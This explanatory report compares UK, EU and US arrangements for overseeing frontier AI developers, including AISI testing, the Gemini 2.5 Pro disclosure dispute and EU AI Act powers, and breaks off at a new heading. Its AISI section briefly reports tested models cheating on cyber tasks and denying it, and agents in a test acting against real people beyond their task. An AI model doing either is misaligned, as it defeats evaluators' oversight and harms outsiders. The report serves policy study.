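# How the UK, France and Germany govern frontier AI developers, compared with the US and China

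## The firms, the governments and the forms of control

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Governments can control such companies by accepting promises, demanding information, testing models, ordering a model off the market, or forbidding any release they have not approved. They can also buy shares in a developer, buy its products, or block its sale to a foreign owner. The main cases here are the UK, France and Germany, compared with the US and China, where most of the strongest models come from. The central question is whether a company must get a government's consent before release. Release means making a model or service available to users outside the company, which some laws and companies call "deployment".

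### Three European firms

| | Google DeepMind | Mistral | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2010 | 2023 | 2017 |
| Base | London | Paris | Cologne |
| Owners | Alphabet, Google's US parent company | Founders and investors, among them ASML, Samsung, the French public bank Bpifrance and the state of Luxembourg | Founder and investors, among them Benchmark, IVP and Index Ventures |
| What it builds | General-purpose models (Gemini) and scientific systems such as AlphaFold | General-purpose models that anyone can download | Translation of text and speech for businesses |
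| Latest models | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (October and November 2026) | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Aure v2 (November 2026) |

Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google, an American company, has owned it since 2014. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, call it the most influential British AI company. Its ties to Google tightened in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis, a co-founder, was becoming chairman and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the lab without the title of chief executive and report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A British minister who wanted to delay a Gemini launch would therefore be dealing with a London lab whose head reports to an executive in California.

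Google released its newest generation of models in stages. Mills (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, that a small group of cybersecurity partners was getting Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for everyone on 13 October, and Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 10 November.

Mistral is the youngest of the three and has the most mixed ownership. Its founders are Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that print computer chips, became the main shareholder in September 2025 with 11%, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) names Samsung as the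 lead investor and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg as a new investor; Bpifrance already held shares.

Mistral's latest model, Large 4, is open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own computers. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights later that month. The company describes the model as competitive with the strongest open models in the world and well ahead of any other open model from the US or Europe. It claims to beat the leading closed models only in some areas, such as locating objects in images, which puts Mistral near the frontier but probably not at it.

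DeepL is a translation company, not a frontier developer by the definition above. It contrasts its specialised language models with general-purpose models that learn from the public internet. In 2026 it commissioned 48,000 blind tests by language experts, covering 16 language pairs, against Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepL reports that it won 94% of the head-to-head comparisons. Even if taken at face value, this result from the company's own tests shows only that DeepL is a leader in translation. The tests did not measure programming, science or the other abilities that worry governments about frontier models. Aure v2, which DeepL (2026) launched on 26 November, translates live speech and is just as specialised. DeepL is still a useful German case because it shows how much of AI law applies to a successful company that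 does not build the most powerful models.

### Five forms of direct control

The direct forms of control differ in how much a launch depends on the government. A hypothetical company, Tern, has finished training a general-purpose model and plans to open it to paying customers at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday.

The weakest form of control is a voluntary promise. Tern has told ministers that it will test the model for certain dangers and publish the results, but no law punishes it for breaking that promise. It launches at nine whether or not it has kept its word, and the worst it faces is bad press and an angry minister. Such promises can still change what companies do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice of releasing models in stages back to 2019, when OpenAI adopted it for GPT-2, an early language model, to give people time to assess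 the risks.

Notification requires a developer to tell an authority about its model, but not to wait for consent. Tern sends in the form and launches at nine. If Tern forgets the form, the authority may fine it, but the launch is still lawful. The government learns that the model exists and, if the form is well designed, roughly what the model can do.

In pre-release testing, a government body examines the model before the public can use it, either by agreement or because the law requires it. Tern gave the testers access some weeks earlier, and by Tuesday they have told it what they found. Testing alone doesn't give the government power to block a release, so Tern may launch at nine even if the findings are worrying. In a recent example of testing by agreement, a US executive order of June 2026 provides for a "voluntary" government preview of certain models before any other outside partner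 gets them. RUSI objects less to the preview than to its secrecy, since a classified threshold determines which models it covers. RUSI also warns against expecting too much of early tests, because a model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to what people will be able to do with it in practice.

A power to stop is legal authority to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, before or after release. If no order has come by nine, Tern launches. An order may still come on Wednesday, or in a year, and Tern must then comply or fight it in court. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and it suspended access for everyone.

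Prior approval is the strongest form of control. It makes releasing a model unlawful until a public authority has approved the release, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model. Most countries regulate new medicines this way.

A power to stop and a power of approval both let a government keep a model from the public. If the authority is slow, understaffed or unsure, the model stays on the market under a power to stop but stays in the lab under a power of approval. Supporters of approval can point to harms that a later order could not undo, while opponents can point to the harmless products that approval would also delay.

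The ranking is by legal force, which can differ from the pressure a company actually faces. A company that hopes for defence contracts may find it hard to refuse a voluntary preview. RUSI makes this point about the American arrangement, writing that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Some procedures also fall between two forms. China calls its system filing, but it has much in common with prior approval, because officials assess a public AI service and enter it on a list before launch.

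### Owners, customers and takeovers

Governments can also influence a developer without regulating its models, by owning shares in it. Shares give a government votes and information, and perhaps a seat on the board. A minority stake would rarely be enough to stop a launch such as Tern's on Tuesday, but the government might have learned of the plan months earlier. Bpifrance and Luxembourg already hold publicly funded stakes in Mistral. The US federal government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and RUSI notes that President Trump and other officials have also spoken in favour of stakes in AI companies.

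Like any large customer, the state can write security tests into a contract, ask for a special version, or take its business elsewhere. It also has leverage that ordinary buyers lack, such as the power to warn others away from a supplier. For example, the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such measures could make Tern's launch expensive, though they would not make it unlawful.

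Investment screening is government review of takeovers and share purchases on security grounds, with power to forbid a deal or attach conditions. It has no effect on a launch itself, but it matters when a foreign company offers to buy Tern, because the buyer will decide about every later launch. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab stayed in London but the final say over its products moved abroad. Governments designed export control for security too. It bars a technology from going to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence, and the June order against Anthropic showed that it can also work as a power to stop.

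### Models, services and uses

Official answers about AI approval often depend on whether the thing to be approved is a model, a service or a use. A model is the trained system, in practice a very large file of weights. A service is a product through which people reach the model, such as a chat website or a connection for other companies' software. A use is a particular task in a particular setting. For example, the website where customers talk to Tern's model is a service, and sorting a hospital's X-rays with that model is a use.

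A rule can apply to any one of these without applying to the others. A health minister could truthfully say that nobody needs permission to release an AI model, even while the company selling the X-ray product waits for a medical certificate. British policy has concentrated on uses. Ritchie and colleagues describe a strategy in which existing regulators govern AI where people apply it, and contrast this with the EU, which also regulates the development of the most advanced models. China's filing duty applies to services open to the public. The three governments could therefore give different answers about whether they approve AI without contradicting one another.

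The distinction matters in practice for open-weight models. If a government ordered Mistral to shut down its hosted version of Large 4, copies that others had already downloaded would keep working. A power to stop such a model is therefore most useful before the weights are released. Customers may see the continued availability of downloaded copies as an advantage. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral was pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

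### Who makes the law

The UK makes its own AI law. The 2016 vote to leave the EU allowed British rules to diverge from European ones, and successive governments preferred to rely on existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance. The government that took office in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not yet delivered any when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in July 2025.

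France and Germany differ because most of the AI law that binds Mistral and DeepL comes from the EU. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt it. The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. French and German ministers helped negotiate the text, but neither government can change it through national law. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU and has legal powers to demand documents and evaluate models, while national market surveillance authorities check most other AI systems. The French and German governments still control their own national security, purchasing and shareholdings, and decide whether foreign investors may take over companies in their countries.

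Governments outside a company's home country can also regulate it. The AI Act covers developers outside the EU that offer their models there, so Google DeepMind has to follow it for European customers even though the UK has left the EU. The US government also has power over the lab because it is part of an American group. The British government may not have the most power over the lab, even though the lab is based in the UK.

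### The questions for each case

Four questions apply to every country and company that follows.

1. Whose permission does the company need before release? A duty to send information does not count as needing permission, and the answer may differ for a model, a service and a use.
2. Who outside the company sees the model first, and does that happen by agreement or by law?
3. Who can stop the model, before or after release, and on what grounds?
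4. What does the state own or buy, and does that give it any say over releases?

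## The United Kingdom and Google DeepMind

No British law requires Google DeepMind to get permission before releasing a model. The government's programme of new laws for 2026, set out in the King's Speech in May, contained no AI bill. The UK relies instead on a body that tests models by agreement with developers, and on regulators whose powers apply once someone uses AI for a particular purpose.

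### How the AI Security Institute tests models

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the first international AI safety summit, which was held at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

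AISI's current budget is less clear. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The announcement gave no separate figure for AISI.

No Act of Parliament gives AISI any powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. When ministers founded the institute, they said it was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe.

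A test before release therefore starts with the developer's consent. The developer gives AISI access to the new model, sometimes with some safeguards switched off so that testers can see what the model could do without them. The testers ask it expert questions, for example on chemistry and biology. They also set it longer tasks as an agent, in which it can use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. Other testers try to get it to answer requests that it should refuse.

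Models sometimes cheat on tests, so the results need careful reading. In 2026, AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A tester who looked only at the final score could credit a model with a skill it had not used.

Tests can also go wrong in ways that affect outsiders. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber test to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people, well beyond their task. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its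 testing. It had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. A developer now has good reason to ask about AISI's security before giving it an unreleased model.

After the tests, AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can fix problems before launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI's findings are only advice, so a company that disagrees can launch anyway, without having to appeal. The institute or a minister could make the dispute public, but AISI might then lose early access to the company's next model.

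AISI needs a developer's cooperation to test closed models, but it can download open-weight models and test them without permission. Those tests come too late to keep a model from the public, since its weights are already available. AISI tested the cyber skills of two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Most of AISI's measurements in 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

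### What is public about the tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023, according to the company announcement *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Much less is public about what the tests found. AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models and identified them only by colours. The results showed that several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and that basic tricks could get around the safeguards of all five. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later combined two years of results to show how the most advanced systems were changing. Such publications help ministers understand where AI is heading, but are of little use for deciding whether a particular version of Gemini is safe enough to release.

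Google itself publishes more detail on its individual models, mainly in model cards, which are documents describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google measures its models against "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from March 2025, had not reached these levels for acting autonomously or for the kind of reasoning that would help a model deceive its overseers. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI products hosted by MIT, records these conclusions and notes that Google mentioned outside testers for the Gemini app without naming them.

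Google was more open about Gemini 3, which it launched in November 2025. It said it had given AISI early access, and Isaac and Larter name three private firms that also tested the model: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google's statement about early access didn't include what AISI found or whether Google changed anything as a result.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), its internal rules for severe risks, provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". British law does not require their involvement, so in the UK Google decides when it is appropriate.

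### The agreements of December 2025

Google DeepMind and the government announced two agreements in December 2025, a research memorandum with AISI and a wider partnership with DSIT.

Isaac and Larter write that, under the research memorandum, DeepMind gives AISI access to its models, data and ideas, and the two publish joint work. Subjects include how to monitor a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and how a model can harm people's wellbeing even while following their instructions correctly. The researchers also plan to simulate real work tasks and have experts score them, to help predict how AI will affect jobs. This kind of collaboration may teach AISI more about Google's models than a short pre-launch test would, but it gives the institute no say over the launch.

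The wider agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Its main promises on Google's side are:

- **Security:** "priority technical access" for AISI to Google's frontier models, more exchange of technical information, and joint work on cyber defence.
- **Science:** priority access for British researchers to scientific tools such as AlphaGenome and the AI co-scientist, and support for automated laboratories in the UK.
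- **Public services:** possible engineering help for government departments, work towards a "Gemini for Government" offer, and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

The government promises less, mostly to collaborate, help identify scientific priorities and support the launch of the laboratories. *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal* (Claridge, 2025) reported that DeepMind planned to open its first automated laboratory in the UK in 2026, with human researchers in charge. According to *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025), the deal centres on science and clean energy, including research on nuclear fusion.

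The memorandum is voluntary and "not legally binding", creates no financial commitments, and lasts for 36 months. It also provides that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for government contracts, so on paper DSIT cannot use contracts to reward Google for giving AISI good access or punish it for giving poor access.

The memorandum also does not define "priority technical access" or mention a date before release. Similar wording goes back to June 2023, when Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models. "Early" is fairly clear, but "priority" could mean only that AISI gets access before other outside researchers. If Google gave AISI a model a week after launch, but before any university received similar access, it could plausibly claim to have kept the 2025 promise.

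### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Earlier that year, Google had given AISI a major model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, after its launch. The episode is the clearest British test so far of what happens when people accuse a developer of breaking a voluntary promise.

At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best models of the time. According to Fortune (2025), that pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to assess the risks of their models before release and to be open about how they did so. They also committed to explaining how, "if at all", they involve outsiders such as governments in assessing the risks.

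Most of the dates below come from a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, without a model card. |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter that there was no card because the release was experimental. |
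| 9 April | Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about AISI's involvement. |
| 16 April | Google published a model card with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testing. |
| 28 April | Google added a 17-page account of its tests, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. |
| 29 August | PauseAI published an open letter of complaint from 60 British parliamentarians. |

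The April update reported significant improvements in areas including hacking, though Google did not yet consider them dangerous. By then the public had been using the model for over a month.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, criticised the first model card when it appeared. Bankston told Fortune that the results might be missing because Google had released its most powerful model before finishing its tests, or because it had adopted a policy of holding results back until a model reached all users. The second explanation would be less alarming, but early users would still lack the information.

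The parliamentarians came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they accused the company of violating its safety commitments. In a letter to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, they called the release a dangerous precedent and asked Google to clarify what it had committed to.

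Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by AISI. But it confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI only after the March release.

The complaint is strongest on disclosure. Google let the public use the model for 22 days before it published a model card, and calling the release experimental does not change that. It also went months without saying clearly whether a government had tested the model, although it had promised at Seoul to explain something very close to this. The complaint is weaker on testing. The words "if at all" in the Seoul text allow a company to involve no government, provided it is open about this. Google was therefore not obliged to let AISI test the model before launch, even though AISI exists largely to do such tests.

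No British authority could fine Google or withdraw the model, even if the company had broken its promises. The parliamentarians could only embarrass it. Their letter may have had some effect, since Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 less than three months later, but Google had worked with AISI long before the letter.

### British law on the use of AI

British regulators have much more power over what companies do with a model in the UK. Google's size does not exempt it, and several of the laws allow very large fines.

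Data protection law applies whenever Google or a customer uses information about identifiable people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can demand documents, order a company to stop using the data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company must also assess the risks of certain sensitive uses in advance, and consult the ICO if it can't reduce a high risk. This duty comes closer to prior approval than most British rules on AI, but it applies to uses of personal data, so a company can finish and release a model without triggering it.

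From 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to help test Streams, an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, partly because it had not properly told patients how it would use their records. The ICO required the hospital group to sign formal undertakings, including one to commission an audit, but did not fine it or ban the app. The ruling did not apply to DeepMind, which processed the data on behalf of the Royal Free, the party legally in charge of it. The customer can therefore carry the main legal responsibility for how it uses an AI company's product.

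The ICO has also taken action over a chatbot that was already on the market. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because it suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of the chatbot, My AI. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop using British users' data for the product. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024.

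The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to restrict a service in the UK. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines. It covers an AI tool that searches several websites, but a chatbot that only exchanges messages with its user can fall outside the main duties.

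Ministers can now close that gap without a new Act of Parliament. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 April, lets them amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The regulations may cover internet services that can generate AI content, including services provided from outside the UK. They must aim to reduce the harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. Ministers could use the regulations to give Ofcom the same powers over chatbots that it has over social media, including the power to impose fines.

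Such regulations could affect Google's launches. Under the Online Safety Act, social media companies must assess the risk of illegal content before significantly changing their service. If ministers extended that duty to chatbots, Google might have to do the same before adding a new model to the Gemini app. Google would make the assessment itself, and Ofcom would not need to approve it. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put forward draft regulations by then.

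The Act also contains narrower rules. In *Online Safety*, the law firm Osborne Clarke describes new offences aimed at AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. These offences apply to companies as well as individuals. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, expects ministers to use their new powers soon. Its *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicts stricter duties for chatbot providers, especially concerning children, under this Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law at about the same time.

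Competition law applies to Google because of its strength in search. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to set rules for how Google treats users and other businesses. The decision covered the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, although the authority said it would keep that exclusion under review. The authority can use these powers to protect choice and fair dealing, but not to ban a model because it might help someone build a weapon.

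On 12 October 2026, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. The bill, which Parliament had not yet passed, sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The changes could cover AI systems that escape human control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He could only appeal to them, because he had no legal power to stop a release on those grounds.

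### What the state owns and buys

The British government has no stake in Google DeepMind. Its main vehicle for investing in AI companies is the Sovereign AI Unit, which it created in 2025 with up to £500 million to support British AI firms. This is separate from the £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence that the government announced in 2026. The unit may gain some influence over the young companies it invests in, one of which might some day train frontier models, but it gives the government no vote in decisions about Gemini.

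The state has a little more leverage as a customer, but departments that adopt Gemini may come to depend on it. The Cabinet Office reported that two pilot projects using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems, and ministers want to extend the work. A government that uses such models to defend its own networks would lose some of that protection if it kept them out of the country.

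### What American ownership changes

DSIT's partner in the wider memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Hassabis signed for the company. DeepMind's London offices are subject to British law despite their American ownership, so Parliament could require any company that develops advanced AI in the UK to let AISI test its models. Google would then have to comply or move the work elsewhere. Without such a law, AISI depends on Google's promise, and the US government may want the company to do something other than what it promised.

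In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Google's competitors, not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior US official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the official's reasoning would also apply to Google.

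By 11 October the White House had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That can be most of the time available for testing a model before launch. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

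Google began its staged release of Gemini 4 Argon during those 17 days. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google voluntarily gave the US government early access, but did not mention any such access for the UK. Google made the model generally available the day after Narayan spoke.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will get privileged access. They want it to rely less on testing before release, help build a British industry of independent AI testers, and research difficult problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. This would make AISI more useful even when companies or Washington withhold models from it, but it would not replace early access, because outside testers also need the developer's permission.

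Britain also has few ways to undo Google's ownership of DeepMind. The National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers, took effect in 2022, eight years after the purchase.

By the end of November 2026 the government was more worried about AI but had gained no new power over releases. AISI's directors warned the prime minister of growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He hopes to secure it through the G20, which the UK will lead in 2027. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggested that the timetable could shift dramatically, given how much had changed in Burnham's first four months in office.

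On 28 November, Burnham also called Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, to ask how worried he was about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The prime minister asked AI companies to be open about their work and offered them AISI's help in testing their models, though they remain free to decline it.

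## The EU rules on general-purpose AI models

The EU has most of the legal powers that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine a developer, demand documents from it, examine its model and require it to withdraw the model. But the EU AI Act does not require developers to ask for permission before releasing a model.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and work as a component of many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Companies that adjust someone else's model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

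A developer can also place a model on the market without selling the model itself. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), building a model into one's own product usually counts. A company therefore generally could not escape the rules by keeping its model on its own servers and selling only a chatbot.

### Duties for every model

Article 53 in the European Commission's edition of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

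- Keep documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask.
- Give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes respecting notices from rights holders who do not want others to mine their work for data.
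- Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Only the training summary has to be public. Companies must also prepare technical documentation, but they can keep it in their files until an authority asks for it, so the AI Office may know very little about an ordinary general-purpose model when it launches. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

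Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely, and if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that permits only research would not qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory, and the exemption doesn't apply to models classed as having systemic risk.

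### The threshold of 10^25 operations

In EU law, "systemic risk" refers to the dangers of the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health or security that could spread widely. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model.

A common estimate of training compute is:

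training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

Mistral Large 3, which Mistral released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token. Only the 41 billion count in the estimate:

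10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 billion) ≈ 41 trillion tokens

Mistral published the parameter counts but not the number of training tokens, so this calculation can't show whether Large 3 passes the threshold. The company said it trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip managed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for this kind of work, together they would reach 10^25 operations in about 96 days. A three-month training run would therefore come close to the threshold, and a four-month run would pass it.

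Compute is only a proxy for ability, and better training methods can produce a stronger model with too few operations to meet the threshold. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

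Developers can also argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, though Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally". The model stays in the class unless they persuade the Commission. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider, and must give new reasons. The Commission has to publish a list of the models in the class, but it may leave out business secrets.

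### Extra duties for the most capable models

A developer's first extra duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will meet it. Suppose Tern decides to train a model with 41 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The run will take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which Tern can calculate before training starts. It must therefore notify the Commission at the planning stage, perhaps half a year before anyone outside the company could use the model. It does not have to wait for a reply before training or launching.

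Article 55 adds four continuing duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.

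These rules leave the first judgement about safety to the developer. Tern designs the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. The AI Office has to find out about any decision it disagrees with and then intervene.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act is vague about how much testing is enough and how fast "without undue delay" is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of these details. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a longer one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk.

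Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write a framework that states which levels of risk they will accept and what they will do as a model approaches those levels. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. For each new model, they must write a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and give it to the AI Office by the time of release. The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 working days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report first.

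The report to the AI Office is probably the Code's most useful addition. Under the Act alone, the AI Office learns early that a powerful model is coming but may have to ask for the developer's test findings. The Code should get those findings to the Office around launch day, though the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the report before releasing the model.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report after a serious incident:

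| Type of incident | Time after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, as did Mistral, which had lobbied for lighter rules on models. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

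Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Those that sign can rely on the Code to show compliance until official European standards replace it. Those that do not sign must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

### The AI Office's powers, article by article

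The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, and these remain its preferred tool. The Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. Four articles contain most of those powers.

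Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must give the purpose of the request, a deadline and the possible fines. A provider can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading information even if its model is safe.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if it cannot judge compliance from the documents, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

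Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and it can require the developer to switch off logs that would show the company what the evaluators do. Britain's AI Security Institute can get comparable access only if a developer offers it.

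Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A request for withdrawal or recall doesn't require such a finding and must only be "necessary and appropriate". If the provider offers its own remedies in talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

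Under Article 101, a company that ignores one of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, which is less than Google's parent Alphabet makes in a year, the limit would be €9 billion. A small developer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

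Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A dispute over a fine could therefore continue after the model involved is no longer on the market.

### Testing before release

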